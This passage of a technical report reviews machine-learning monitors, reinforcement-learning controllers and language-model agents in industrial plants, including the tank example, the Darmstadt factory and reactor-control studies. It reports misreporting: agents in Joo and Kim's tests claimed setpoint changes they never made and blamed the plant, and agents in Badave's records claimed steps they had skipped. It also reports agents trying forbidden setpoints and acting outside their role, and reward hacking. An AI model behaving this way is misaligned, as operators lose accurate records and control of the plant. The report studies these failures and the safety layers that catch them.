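Bad training data can have the same effect from the start. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), a study of wind turbines, criticises earlier work for not removing obvious outliers, which lets anomalies distort what counts as normal. The SafeML method that Arshadizadeh and colleagues used can flag when live data no longer resemble the training data. But it would react to both the new street and the leak, and someone would still have to find out which had triggered it.

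Acting on a model's output can also change the system so that the model is no longer accurate. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives a hypothetical example. A power station uses AI to analyse turbine maintenance data and decide which tasks it can cut. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often without good reason, and each trip can cause a reactor trip. The reactor's protection system then has to act more often than it should. The regulators present this as a case of an AI system whose failure seems to have little or no direct effect on safety.

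They do not explain why the model would cut too much, but one plausible reason is that its data come from a well-maintained turbine. If a bearing has not failed in ten years of annual inspections, the inspections look unnecessary, although they may be why it has not failed. Once the station stops them, the old data no longer describe the turbine. Suppose turbine faults then raise the number of reactor trips from one a year to three, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. Failed shutdowns would rise from one in 10,000 years to three, even though the protection system had not changed.

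CISA and its partners describe a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. They require it to detect failures reliably, but the only risk they list is that the owner could replace equipment too early. It would be more dangerous for the model to classify a failing generator as healthy.

### What learned monitors miss and what they find

The Tennessee Eastman Process is a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades to compare fault detectors. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on fault-free data from the simulation and tested it on 20 kinds of fault. They measured how likely a faulty stretch of data was to get a higher anomaly score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.77, but the results for four faults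 were between 0.50 and 0.54. Most other studies leave out three of those four because researchers widely regard them as undetectable.

Some of the results depend heavily on how a disturbance behaves over time:

| What changes | Sudden, lasting change | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water temperature | 0.515 | 0.887 |
| Condenser cooling water temperature | 0.633 | 0.931 |

Lasting changes are likely harder for the network to detect than random variation because control loops can compensate for them and return most readings to normal, while random variation keeps disturbing the readings. The network's design may also contribute, because the researchers subtract the average from each stretch of data, which removes any constant offset. The network scored well on a slow drift in the plant's chemistry, at 0.918, but this score doesn't measure how late it detected the drift.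 Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that monitors with a broad definition of normal tend to detect gradual faults only after the best time to intervene.

Islam and Carden (2026) studied the breadth of that definition in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used the same simulated plant, which can make two products in different proportions. They trained one monitor on three production modes together and a separate monitor for each mode. In stress tests, the combined monitor missed the deviation in 77.8% of scenarios, while the separate monitors caught every one. However, the tests used ordinary changes between modes as a stand-in for attacks, and the two designs performed about equally on standard measures, so the gap is probably much smaller for real faults. Both designs used a threshold that about 5% of normal readings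 exceed. With a reading every three minutes, that is about 24 false alarms a day if each of those readings triggers an alarm.

Results from real equipment are more encouraging. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) tested a learned monitor on data from 93 substations that pass heat from a shared network to buildings. It detected 60% of faults before a customer reported a problem, on average 3.9 days earlier, and was 98% accurate on normal behaviour. The researchers excluded faults that the data could not reveal, such as those in a building's own heating system, so the detection rate for all faults would be lower. But their records covered only faults that customers noticed, and the monitor may also detect faults that only waste heat.

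The best argument for learned monitors is that without one, the utility would have heard about all of these faults from its customers, so early detections help and misses leave it no worse off. This argument depends on people continuing to look for faults themselves, and CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can overlook safety-critical information when the AI misses it. In district heating, most faults the monitor misses eventually show up as cold flats. A corroding pipe in a chemical plant may give no such sign before it bursts, and an owner who has cut inspections because of the monitor may have no other way to find it in time.

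## Learned controllers outside the conditions they were trained on

A controller's mistake can change the plant itself, for example by moving a valve, whereas a monitor that misses a leak leaves the plant as it was. The controller's action also changes the readings it receives on the next cycle, so one mistake can lead to another.

### How a neural controller learns and what it computes

A neural controller is a neural network that takes sensor readings as input and outputs commands for actuators. Engineers usually train one by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, they collect records of a skilled operator or an existing controller and adjust the network until it gives nearly the same command for the same readings. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, and a formula called the reward scores each result. For the tank, the reward could subtract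 points for every centimetre between the level and 3 m, and for the electricity the pump uses. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to a high total, which is usually:

total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the controller acts every three minutes and γ is 0.99, a reward 24 hours away counts for only 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%, of its full value. The controller therefore has little incentive in training to fill the tank tonight for tomorrow's demand.

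Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and the early ones go badly. A controller trained on a real tank would repeatedly let it overflow or run dry, so engineers normally train it in a simulator.

After training, developers usually keep the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, fixed. On each control cycle, the network multiplies the sensor readings by its weights, adds up the results and applies simple nonlinear functions to the sums, repeating this layer by layer until the last layer gives the command. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle whose network turns 48 distance readings into two wheel speeds. Chemical processes are harder to control because the sensors show only part of the process and an action may take several cycles to have its effect. *LLM-Guided Contextual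 Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) therefore proposes a controller that also takes in its own recent actions and the time since each one.

The same arithmetic produces a command for any set of readings, and nothing in it checks whether the training covered them.

### Unfamiliar conditions and compounding errors

Suppose engineers train a network to imitate the tank's formula, using a year of records in which the level stayed between 2 and 4 m and the inflow ranged from 0.01 to 0.03 m³ per second. The network copies the formula so closely over this range that no test on those records could have distinguished the two controllers. Then a water main bursts and the outflow doubles to 0.04 m³ per second. Under the formula, the level would fall and settle at 1 m, where the inflow is also 0.04. The training data has no examples from below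 2 m. If the network's output levels off at 0.03, the highest inflow in that data, the tank loses 1 mm per second and runs dry 33 minutes after passing 2 m.

The network could also happen to continue the formula's straight line below 2 m and do just as well, but the records don't determine what it does there. By contrast, an engineer can read the formula and work out its output for any level.

Small errors can carry a controller into unfamiliar conditions without a burst main. Suppose a network makes a wrong decision once in 10,000 steps under familiar conditions, and it makes 480 decisions a day. If it recovers at once from each mistake, it makes about 0.05 wrong decisions per day. If a mistake takes the process somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision that day is also wrong, the average is roughly:

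wrong decisions = error rate × (number of steps)² ÷ 2

This comes to about 11 per day, more than 200 times as many. Real controllers fall between these extremes. Feedback often removes small errors, as the tank's formula does when it closes a gap in the level. Errors compound only if they lead to readings that the network handles worse. Testing commands one at a time would not show whether errors shrink or compound, so Imrie and colleagues argue for judging whole sequences of steps.

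### The gap between simulator and plant

A controller trained in a simulator can exploit anything the simulator gets wrong. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such a controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, a heat store and two engines that produce both heat and electricity. Every three minutes the controller chose one of three settings for each of these four units, which gives 81 combinations. Engineers had tuned the simulator on plant data, and the totals it predicted for electricity and gas use over two days were within 6% and 5% of the measured values, respectively.

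| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real plant | Learned, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller was 18% cheaper than the existing rules in simulation but 4% more expensive in the plant. The cost difference in the plant could be chance, because those tests lasted only three days and started from different temperatures. The learned controller's temperature shortfall was also three times as large as that of the existing rules, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

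The factory was in little danger because the PLC kept direct control of pumps and valves and restored the old rules whenever a buffer tank's temperature left its permitted range. Lademann and colleagues also point out that a plant keeps changing as equipment wears or engineers add units, so even a good simulator may need repeated updates, with retraining each time.

A controller trained in a crude simulator sometimes works well in the real system. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller trained on a simplified thermal model and then run in a real building for a two-month cooling season. The controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Buildings warm and cool slowly, which probably gives a controller more time to correct its mistakes than it would have in a chemical reactor.

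### Hazards missing from the reward

A controller doesn't learn to avoid a hazard that is missing from its reward. Suppose a water tank controller is rewarded only for maintaining the water level and keeping the electricity bill low. It might score well by slamming the inlet valve shut many times an hour, although the pressure surges could crack the pipe. If the simulator doesn't model the pipe either, the crack won't appear in training.

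Even when engineers include a hazard, they have to decide how heavily to penalize it. The vehicle described by Imrie and colleagues loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for hitting an obstacle, so 100 steps in a zone carry the same penalty as a crash. In the Darmstadt factory, fuel has a price but a cold production line or a worn engine doesn't, so the engineers set those weights based on how the old rules behaved. In simulation, the learned controller still cut the engines' average running time from 15.6 hours to 4.4, which means far more starts and stops. The engineers had separately enforced the manufacturer's 3-hour minimum by blocking any command to stop an engine sooner.

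A controller is reward hacking when it scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

### Industrial deployments

Despite these problems, companies have used learned controllers for years and report substantial savings. In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its AI subsidiary, built a system that at first only recommended settings for cooling equipment in data centres, and staff decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings at around 40% of cooling energy. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* announced that the system would control the equipment directly.

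According to ITWeb, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system chooses the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system verifies the actions before carrying them out. ITOps Times reports eight safety mechanisms, including automatic failover and uncertainty estimates. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge* reports that the improvement under direct control grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months.

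Google's system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a primary source, because it could have been predictive control, in which a model forecasts the effects of actions and a separate search picks the best one. The survey does count a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That paper reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites, and the survey adds that the buildings stayed within their comfort limits about as often as before. The engineers could guarantee limits on the controller's commands by blocking any command outside them, but keeping future temperatures within limits depended on the controller's predictions.

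The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) reported that its reinforcement learning controller had run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automation could not handle disturbances such as rain suddenly cooling the column. Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its commands against past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data while experienced operators judged its instructions. When the controller took over, the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and staff had a plan for a malfunction.

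The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. The same model kept working after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. These results suggest that a learned controller can tolerate some changes in conditions. But seasonal weather changes are mostly gradual, and engineers can foresee them and include them in a simulator, unlike a fault nobody has thought of.

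The strongest recent case is at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) reported in October that several learned controllers were running the unit that removes acid gases, such as poisonous hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. In the first results, use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, fell by 10% to 15%, and electricity use fell by about 5%. These figures come from the supplier, and the detailed evaluation was still under way.

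Yokogawa has a commercial interest in these results, but the savings are plausible because several companies have found similar ones and a plant can easily measure its steam use. The evidence on safety is weaker, because Yokogawa does not report how often an interlock acted or an operator took over, and its controllers have always had conventional protection behind them. The results show that a learned controller can work well with that protection, which is a much easier test than working without it.

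### A language model for reactor control

Lee, Roy and colleagues (December 2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model with 360 million parameters to control a simulated nuclear reactor. The model writes commands for the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so lower the reactor's power as they go in. The rods are in two groups, called banks. Each command consists of six numbers: a target position, a start time and a speed for each bank.

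The training data came from KOMODO, an open-source simulator of pressurised water reactors. Each scenario pairs a change in power with a command. The model first learned what commands look like, without the power figures, and then which command goes with which change. Without the first stage, it almost never succeeded.

Lee and colleagues trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenarios and tested each on 2,000 new runs with power changes of up to 50%. In every run the reactor started at the same power, with bank 1 fully withdrawn and bank 2 partly inserted. The model wrote one command, and the simulator calculated the final power.

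| Training scenarios | Runs within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The mean error fell from 10.05% with the smallest training set to 0.61% with the largest. A simple proportional rule got 40.7% of runs within 5%, and a version with six separate settings got 75.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that modern reactor controllers would do better than the simple rule.

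The best model missed the 5% band in 53 of its 2,000 runs. All the misses were in power changes of less than 10%, and nearly all came from commands that moved both banks at once. The error can be as large as the change itself, so a request to lower power by 6% could leave it roughly where it was or lower it by 12%. The paper gives the worst error as under 2%, which can't be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5%.

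If a real plant changed power twice a day under the same conditions as the tests, it would have about 19 such misses a year. These would not in themselves be accidents, because an operator or an ordinary controller would detect the wrong power and move the rods again, whereas the simulation allowed no correction after the first command. Lee and colleagues expect an error above 10% to trigger protective action in a real reactor, and no run had an error that large. The protection system might therefore not respond to the 53 misses, so correcting them would depend on the operator or the ordinary controller.

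The 97.4% result would not carry over to a working plant, because conditions would soon differ from those in the tests. The main model receives no information about where the rods are. Its first command would move them, and the same command could then have a different effect. Another version was trained on two starting arrangements and received the rod positions as input. It got 99.6% of runs within 5% from the original arrangement but only 90.3% from the mirrored one, where the worst error was 21.2%. In the mirrored arrangement, the model relied more on bank 1, whose steps have more effect on the power because it has six rod assemblies to bank 2's four.

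The tests also left out faulty sensors and worn equipment. Even 2,000 runs without a large error can't rule out a rate of one per thousand runs. Lee and colleagues suggest using the model to propose commands, which an operator would try in a simulator before approving. They don't present the results as evidence that the model is safe to deploy.

### Building a safety argument with AMLAS-RL

Before using such a controller, an owner would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Imrie and colleagues, at the University of York, developed AMLAS-RL to build one for reinforcement learning. It adapts an earlier method for other kinds of machine learning and has six stages:

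1. Engineers define the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements.
2. They translate these into requirements for the learned component.
3. They plan the training and the tests, including the choice of simulator.
4. The developers design the reward, train the controller and test it.
5. A separate team verifies it, using tests that the developers have not seen.
6. Engineers put it into the full system and record any errors, along with the steps that led to them.

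Each stage adds part of the argument, and if any stage fails, the engineers return to an earlier one. The researchers demonstrated the method on their simulated delivery vehicle. The last column comes from model checking, in which software calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle.

| | Requirement | Developers' random tests | Verifiers' random tests | Verifiers' tests near an obstacle | Model checking |
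|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every check except the 250 tests that started near an obstacle, where it failed two of the three requirements. Splitting the work between two teams exposed these failures, but only because someone on the second team thought of starting the vehicle there. Verifiers cannot use the method to show that they have thought of every dangerous situation.

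Other steps also depend on judgement. AMLAS-RL takes the safety requirements from the first stage as correct, so if the limit of 20 steps is too generous, the rest of the argument relies on a bad limit. The example also assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which the Darmstadt results make hard to accept for a real plant. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each trip, but the tests report an average of 15.9 steps, which could include many trips with more than 20.

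The 60.2% success rate passes only narrowly. With 1,000 trials, chance alone can easily move the result by 1.5 percentage points, so a vehicle that truly succeeds 59% of the time could well have scored 60.2%. The 57.6% result near an obstacle could also be due to chance, though the jump in time spent in unsafe zones is probably real.

Model checking, though it looks more rigorous, depends on a simplified model that someone has to choose. This one includes the vehicle's remaining energy, its distances from hazards and the stage of its journey, but omits its speed and direction. A vehicle heading for the obstacle therefore looks the same as one driving away from it. The printed formulas also require the vehicle to hit the obstacle on at least 60% of trips and reach its goal on at most 10%. This is probably a typing error, since the reported results fit the intended meaning, but software that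 checked the formulas as printed would have approved a very dangerous vehicle.

AMLAS-RL makes such choices easier to challenge because the engineers must write them down and justify them. In the example, the team revises its training and test plans after the vehicle fails near obstacles. If problems remain after deployment, Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a component that overrides the network with a preset safe action.

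## Language-model agents that operate plants

The reactor model that Lee and colleagues trained received one request and wrote one command. Researchers have also begun to connect general-purpose language models to plants as agents. An agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, for example to read a sensor or change a setpoint. The PLC usually keeps control of the valves, so an agent in charge of the tank would replace the overnight optimiser.

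### How an agent changes a setpoint

Suppose an operator asks an agent to lower the tank to 2.5 m before a repair. The program gives the model this request, a description of the plant and a list of tools, and the model generates text. If the text includes a request to read the level sensor, the program reads it, adds the result to the earlier text and runs the model again. After a few readings and some written reasoning, the model may request a setpoint of 2.5 m. The program sends that number to the PLC, which uses its formula to reduce the inflow until the level falls to 2.5 m.

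Xia's doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), puts a digital twin between the model and the equipment. The twin is software that mirrors the current state of a plant. It gives the model the plant's readings as text and converts the model's output into commands the equipment accepts. Xia concludes that people still need to step in when conditions become safety-critical.

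A language model that operates a plant can fail in some ways that an ordinary controller can't. It can write a fluent sentence about a tank's level even if the program hasn't read the sensor, and it can write that it has changed a setpoint without ever requesting the change. An ordinary controller that calculates the tank's inflow from its level can't produce an inflow without a number for the level.

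| Failure | Example in the tank | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No reading taken | The agent assumes the level is still 3 m, as it was an hour ago | The log of tool requests |
| Invented reading | The sensor tool returns nothing, and the agent reports 2.9 m | The sensor's own record |
| Wrong cause | The agent attributes a falling level to a leak, but an operator has opened a drain | The log of operators' actions |
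| False report of an action | The agent reports a new setpoint of 2.5 m but never requested it | The setpoint stored in the PLC |
| Late answer | The agent takes 50 seconds to respond to a fully open inlet, and the water rises 15 cm | A clock |

Many plants already keep most of these records, but an operator who gets a clear summary from the agent has little reason to open them.

### A test on a real air-handling plant

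In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A rotating wheel of drying material removes the moisture, and a second unit cools, heats or humidifies the air before it reaches the chamber. A programmable logic controller (PLC) controls the main machines, which are commercial products, and several research groups use the plant every day.

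Joo and Kim first tested four open-weight models, which an owner can download and run on site, on nine tasks built from the plant's records rather than on the live plant. The smallest model had 9 billion parameters and the largest, GLM-5.2, had about 750 billion. In five tasks, the agent had to interpret readings, such as a humidity value whose label suggests the wrong location. The other four concerned real incidents. Each task had a trap, which was the most plausible wrong answer. In one task, the drying unit's automatic control had stopped it twice outside its schedule, and the trap was to conclude that the unit was faulty.

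Agents that saw only controller addresses and raw numbers avoided the trap in about 6% of trials. Adding names and units raised the rate to 60.5%, and adding a 45,000-character description of the plant raised it to 80.2%. With the description, GLM-5.2 avoided the trap in 97.8% of trials, and even the smallest model scored higher overall than GLM-5.2 did without it.

These results are better evidence about known problems than new ones. The description helped most in three tasks whose answers it contained, raising trap avoidance by 45 to 70 percentage points. For two of the incidents, the description left out the lesson operators had drawn, and avoidance rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other.

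The agents could also search the plant's operating journal, but they used the search tool in only 4 of 80 trials on the four incidents. In one incident, a humidity reading stuck at 0% had set off a series of shutdowns. Stuck readings are among the most familiar faults in a control loop. Agents always identified this trigger when the lesson was in their prompt, but when the lesson was only in the journal, they earned a third of the available points for identifying it.

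For the second part, Joo and Kim let agents change setpoints on the live plant in 14 runs. The agents ran on GLM-5.2 and gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model from OpenAI. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, a measure of its moisture, from below −24°C to between −24°C and −21°C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, and a rise of 0.3°C to 0.9°C counted as success. Each run allowed changes to a single setpoint, but the researchers didn't tell the agent which one or how far it could move it.

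Every command had to pass through a safety layer, fixed code that ran the same checks in every run. It checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something at the plant. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the layer wrote the new value to the controller, read it back and recorded it.

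The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs took 57 to 65 minutes. Both failed runs began with the chamber warmer than usual after other groups' experiments, so the target may have been out of reach. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. The other ended after 41 minutes because the layer had rejected five commands in a row.

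Of the 61 commands that reached the safety layer, it refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not allowed in that run | 11 |
| Drying-wheel setpoint, not allowed in that run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not allowed in that run | 1 |
| Total change above the limit | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

These should not be counted as 25 dangerous commands. An agent could find the permitted setpoint only by trying, and the plant's description recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. The limit on total change was also tight. Raising the supply air by the full 3°C allowed would warm the chamber by only about 0.5°C, but the agent was instructed to warm it by 0.6°C.

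Still, the refusals show how an agent with a goal and a good description of a plant tries to adjust whatever the description connects to that goal. On a plant without such a layer, the agent would have changed the chilled water 11 times, which nobody had intended it to do. The agent also did not always change its behavior after a refusal. In the run that ended after 41 minutes, it kept requesting changes after reaching the limit.

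### Actions that never happened

Joo and Kim also had two language models check each factual claim the agents made against the prompt and tool results from the same turn. With GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run had no support. With gpt-5.6-sol, which took fresh readings before every answer, the range was 4% to 19%.

Some unsupported claims may have been true, for example if the agent repeated a reading from ten minutes earlier. The comparison between the models is also uneven, because gpt-5.6-sol ran only the dew-point task and was one of the judges. However, the other judge's shares were very similar from run to run, so favouritism probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

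In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In the worst case, a temperature run, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, and for four of them it gave a value supposedly read back from the controller. Twice the agent saw that the real setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

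Nobody was in danger, because the task was only to warm a test chamber by a fraction of a degree. Every setpoint change during the runs went through the safety layer, and the original setting was back in place at the end of each run. But the layer's limits played no part in this failure, because the layer can only refuse bad commands and no command arrived.

On a different task, the same failure could injure someone. Suppose the tank has a hatch in its wall at 2.7 m, and a repair crew needs the water below it. The operator asks for 2.5 m and the agent reports that it has changed the setpoint, but the level stays at 3 m. When the crew opens the hatch, water pours out. The trip doesn't act because it is set at 4.5 m. If the agent then attributes the problem to the plant, it could also send technicians to look for a fault in a working controller.

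This failure is easy to detect from the safety layer's log, which contained no commands for those three hours. Joo and Kim therefore recommend treating that log, not the agent's account, as the record of what happened. In two runs, they also put the current readings into every prompt and asked again whenever the agent answered without using a tool. The share of unsupported claims in those runs was 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in otherwise similar runs, though the two runs were also shorter.

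Unsupported claims are common in other industrial tests too. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) collected 225 records of agents working on simulated maintenance problems, such as finding anomalies in a chiller's data or writing a work order. The agents used six unnamed models and answered 42 questions. Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 68.3% of the records, with rates for individual models ranging from 52.4% to 81.0%.

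The definition of hallucination in this work is very broad, so 68.3% is not the share of wrong answers:

| Type | Share of hallucinations found |
|---|---|
| Skipping a required step or claiming to have completed it | 38.5% |
| Stating something the data contradict | 26.3% |
| Acting outside the agent's assigned role | 19.8% |
| Drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow | 8.5% |
| Referring to an earlier result that doesn't exist | 6.9% |

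In one record, agents were asked whether the flow of condenser water in a chiller had been abnormal during a certain week. One agent downloaded the data and confirmed that they included the flow, and another ran the anomaly detector, which returned an empty result. The agent that wrote the final answer nevertheless reported that there had been anomalies. This invented finding would waste some of a technician's time, but if an agent reported the same empty result as normal flow, a real fault could go unnoticed.

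Using a second language model to catch such errors again raises the problem of false alarms. Badave and colleagues' automated judge flagged 141 of the 153 records with hallucinations, but also 36 of the 71 clean ones. Whether the agent had justified its work clearly was a better sign. Reviewers found hallucinations in 9.1% of records with a clear justification and 94.3% of those without one. However, the judgements of clarity and hallucination overlap, since an invented result is hard to justify clearly. Clarity was also scored only after the agent had finished.

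### Testing each proposal in a simulator first

A safety layer like Joo and Kim's checks whether a command is within limits, but not whether it will work. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) added a simulation in *From Detection to Action*. In their design, conventional software detects a fault. One language-model agent then chooses a target state for the plant, and a second proposes the pump and valve commands or new setpoints to reach it. A digital twin simulates the proposal with the fault present, and fixed rules check the result against the plant's limits. If the proposal fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. After a set number of failures, a conventional fallback takes over.

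A chemical reactor with deposits on its cooling surface shows what such an agent could add. The deposits slow heat removal, and the temperature controller compensates, as the tank's controller did for the leak, until the cooling valve reaches its limit. The agent reduced the feed so that the reaction produced less heat. The reactor made less product but stayed within its limits.

Vyas and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with two small and fairly old OpenAI models and ten runs for each fault:

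| Plant and fault | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, deposits on the cooling surface | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reactor, weak pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing plant, weak pump | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing plant, faulty sensor | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing plant, three other faults | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

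For the reactor, that makes 23 and 28 successes out of 30. A reactor run counted as a failure if the fallback had to take over, so a failure did not mean that the reactor had become unsafe. For the mixing plant, the paper gives totals of 51 and 60 out of 60, although the listed faults cover only 50 runs. The other ten runs probably had no fault.

In the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini's proposals included every pump and valve it needed, but also some it didn't need. With the weak pump, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary because it kept switching on the failing pump. The checks stopped such proposals, but the model often failed to correct the error even after it was explained. With the reactor's stuck cooling valve, GPT-4o-mini never recovered when its first proposal failed, while GPT-4.1-mini always did, usually after about two corrections.

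This protection depends on the digital twin, which can simulate only faults that engineers have already modelled. The tests also assumed that the monitoring software had identified the fault correctly. If a reactor is overheating because of an unexpected side reaction, a proposal that makes it worse may pass the simulation. The simulation may be wrong even for a familiar fault, as another simulation was about the running costs of the Darmstadt factory's learned controller.

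A companion paper, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), explains when a symbolic check is enough and when a simulation is needed. A symbolic check can confirm that a valve exists and that the plant is allowed to move from one operating state to another. But it would accept a temperature setpoint that the cooling system can't reach, which a simulation would catch. The tutorial advises against using an agent where existing rules already cover the faults or where the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

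In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to control a simulated heating system by following a short list of temperature rules. With a checker that could send wrong answers back, the model's agreement with the rules rose after training from 39.5% to 91.5%. But the checker worked out the correct action from the same rules at every step, and used it whenever the model ran out of attempts. A conventional controller with those rules would have been right every time, without the model's average delay of 3.84 seconds. The work is a step towards agents that can follow new written instructions, a task for which a language model could be worth using.

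### What better models have and haven't fixed

Language models are improving quickly at controlling physical equipment. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 25 November 2026, describes a test of ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. As in most plants, the language model controlled only part of the system, and a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

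Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 71.0, compared with 46.1 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without moving them. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total.

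How engineers connect a model to a machine matters as much as the model. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which Astra had to use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the same model, new control software raised the success rate from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

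Stronger models are better at using tools and correcting themselves. When Joo and Kim put the plant's description behind a query tool, GLM-5.2 used the tool in all 27 trials, while one of the smaller models used it in 2. gpt-5.6-sol also made unsupported claims much less often than GLM-5.2. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which would probably do better on the same task.

Speed remains a problem. The fault-recovery agents took 33 to 52 seconds per run on average, long enough for the tank's water to rise 10 to 16 cm. That delay is acceptable for a tank with a trip, but the Uber test car had only 5.6 seconds between first detecting the pedestrian and hitting her. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that even GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, lists delay and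 lower reliability as current limits but predicts that engineers will overcome them.

A capable model can also cause harm after it has been warned of a hazard. In an extra experiment, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once. The robot's persistent trouble grasping objects probably explains many of the breakages. The cause makes little difference to a plant owner, because a warning in the prompt doesn't ensure that the agent can act on it.

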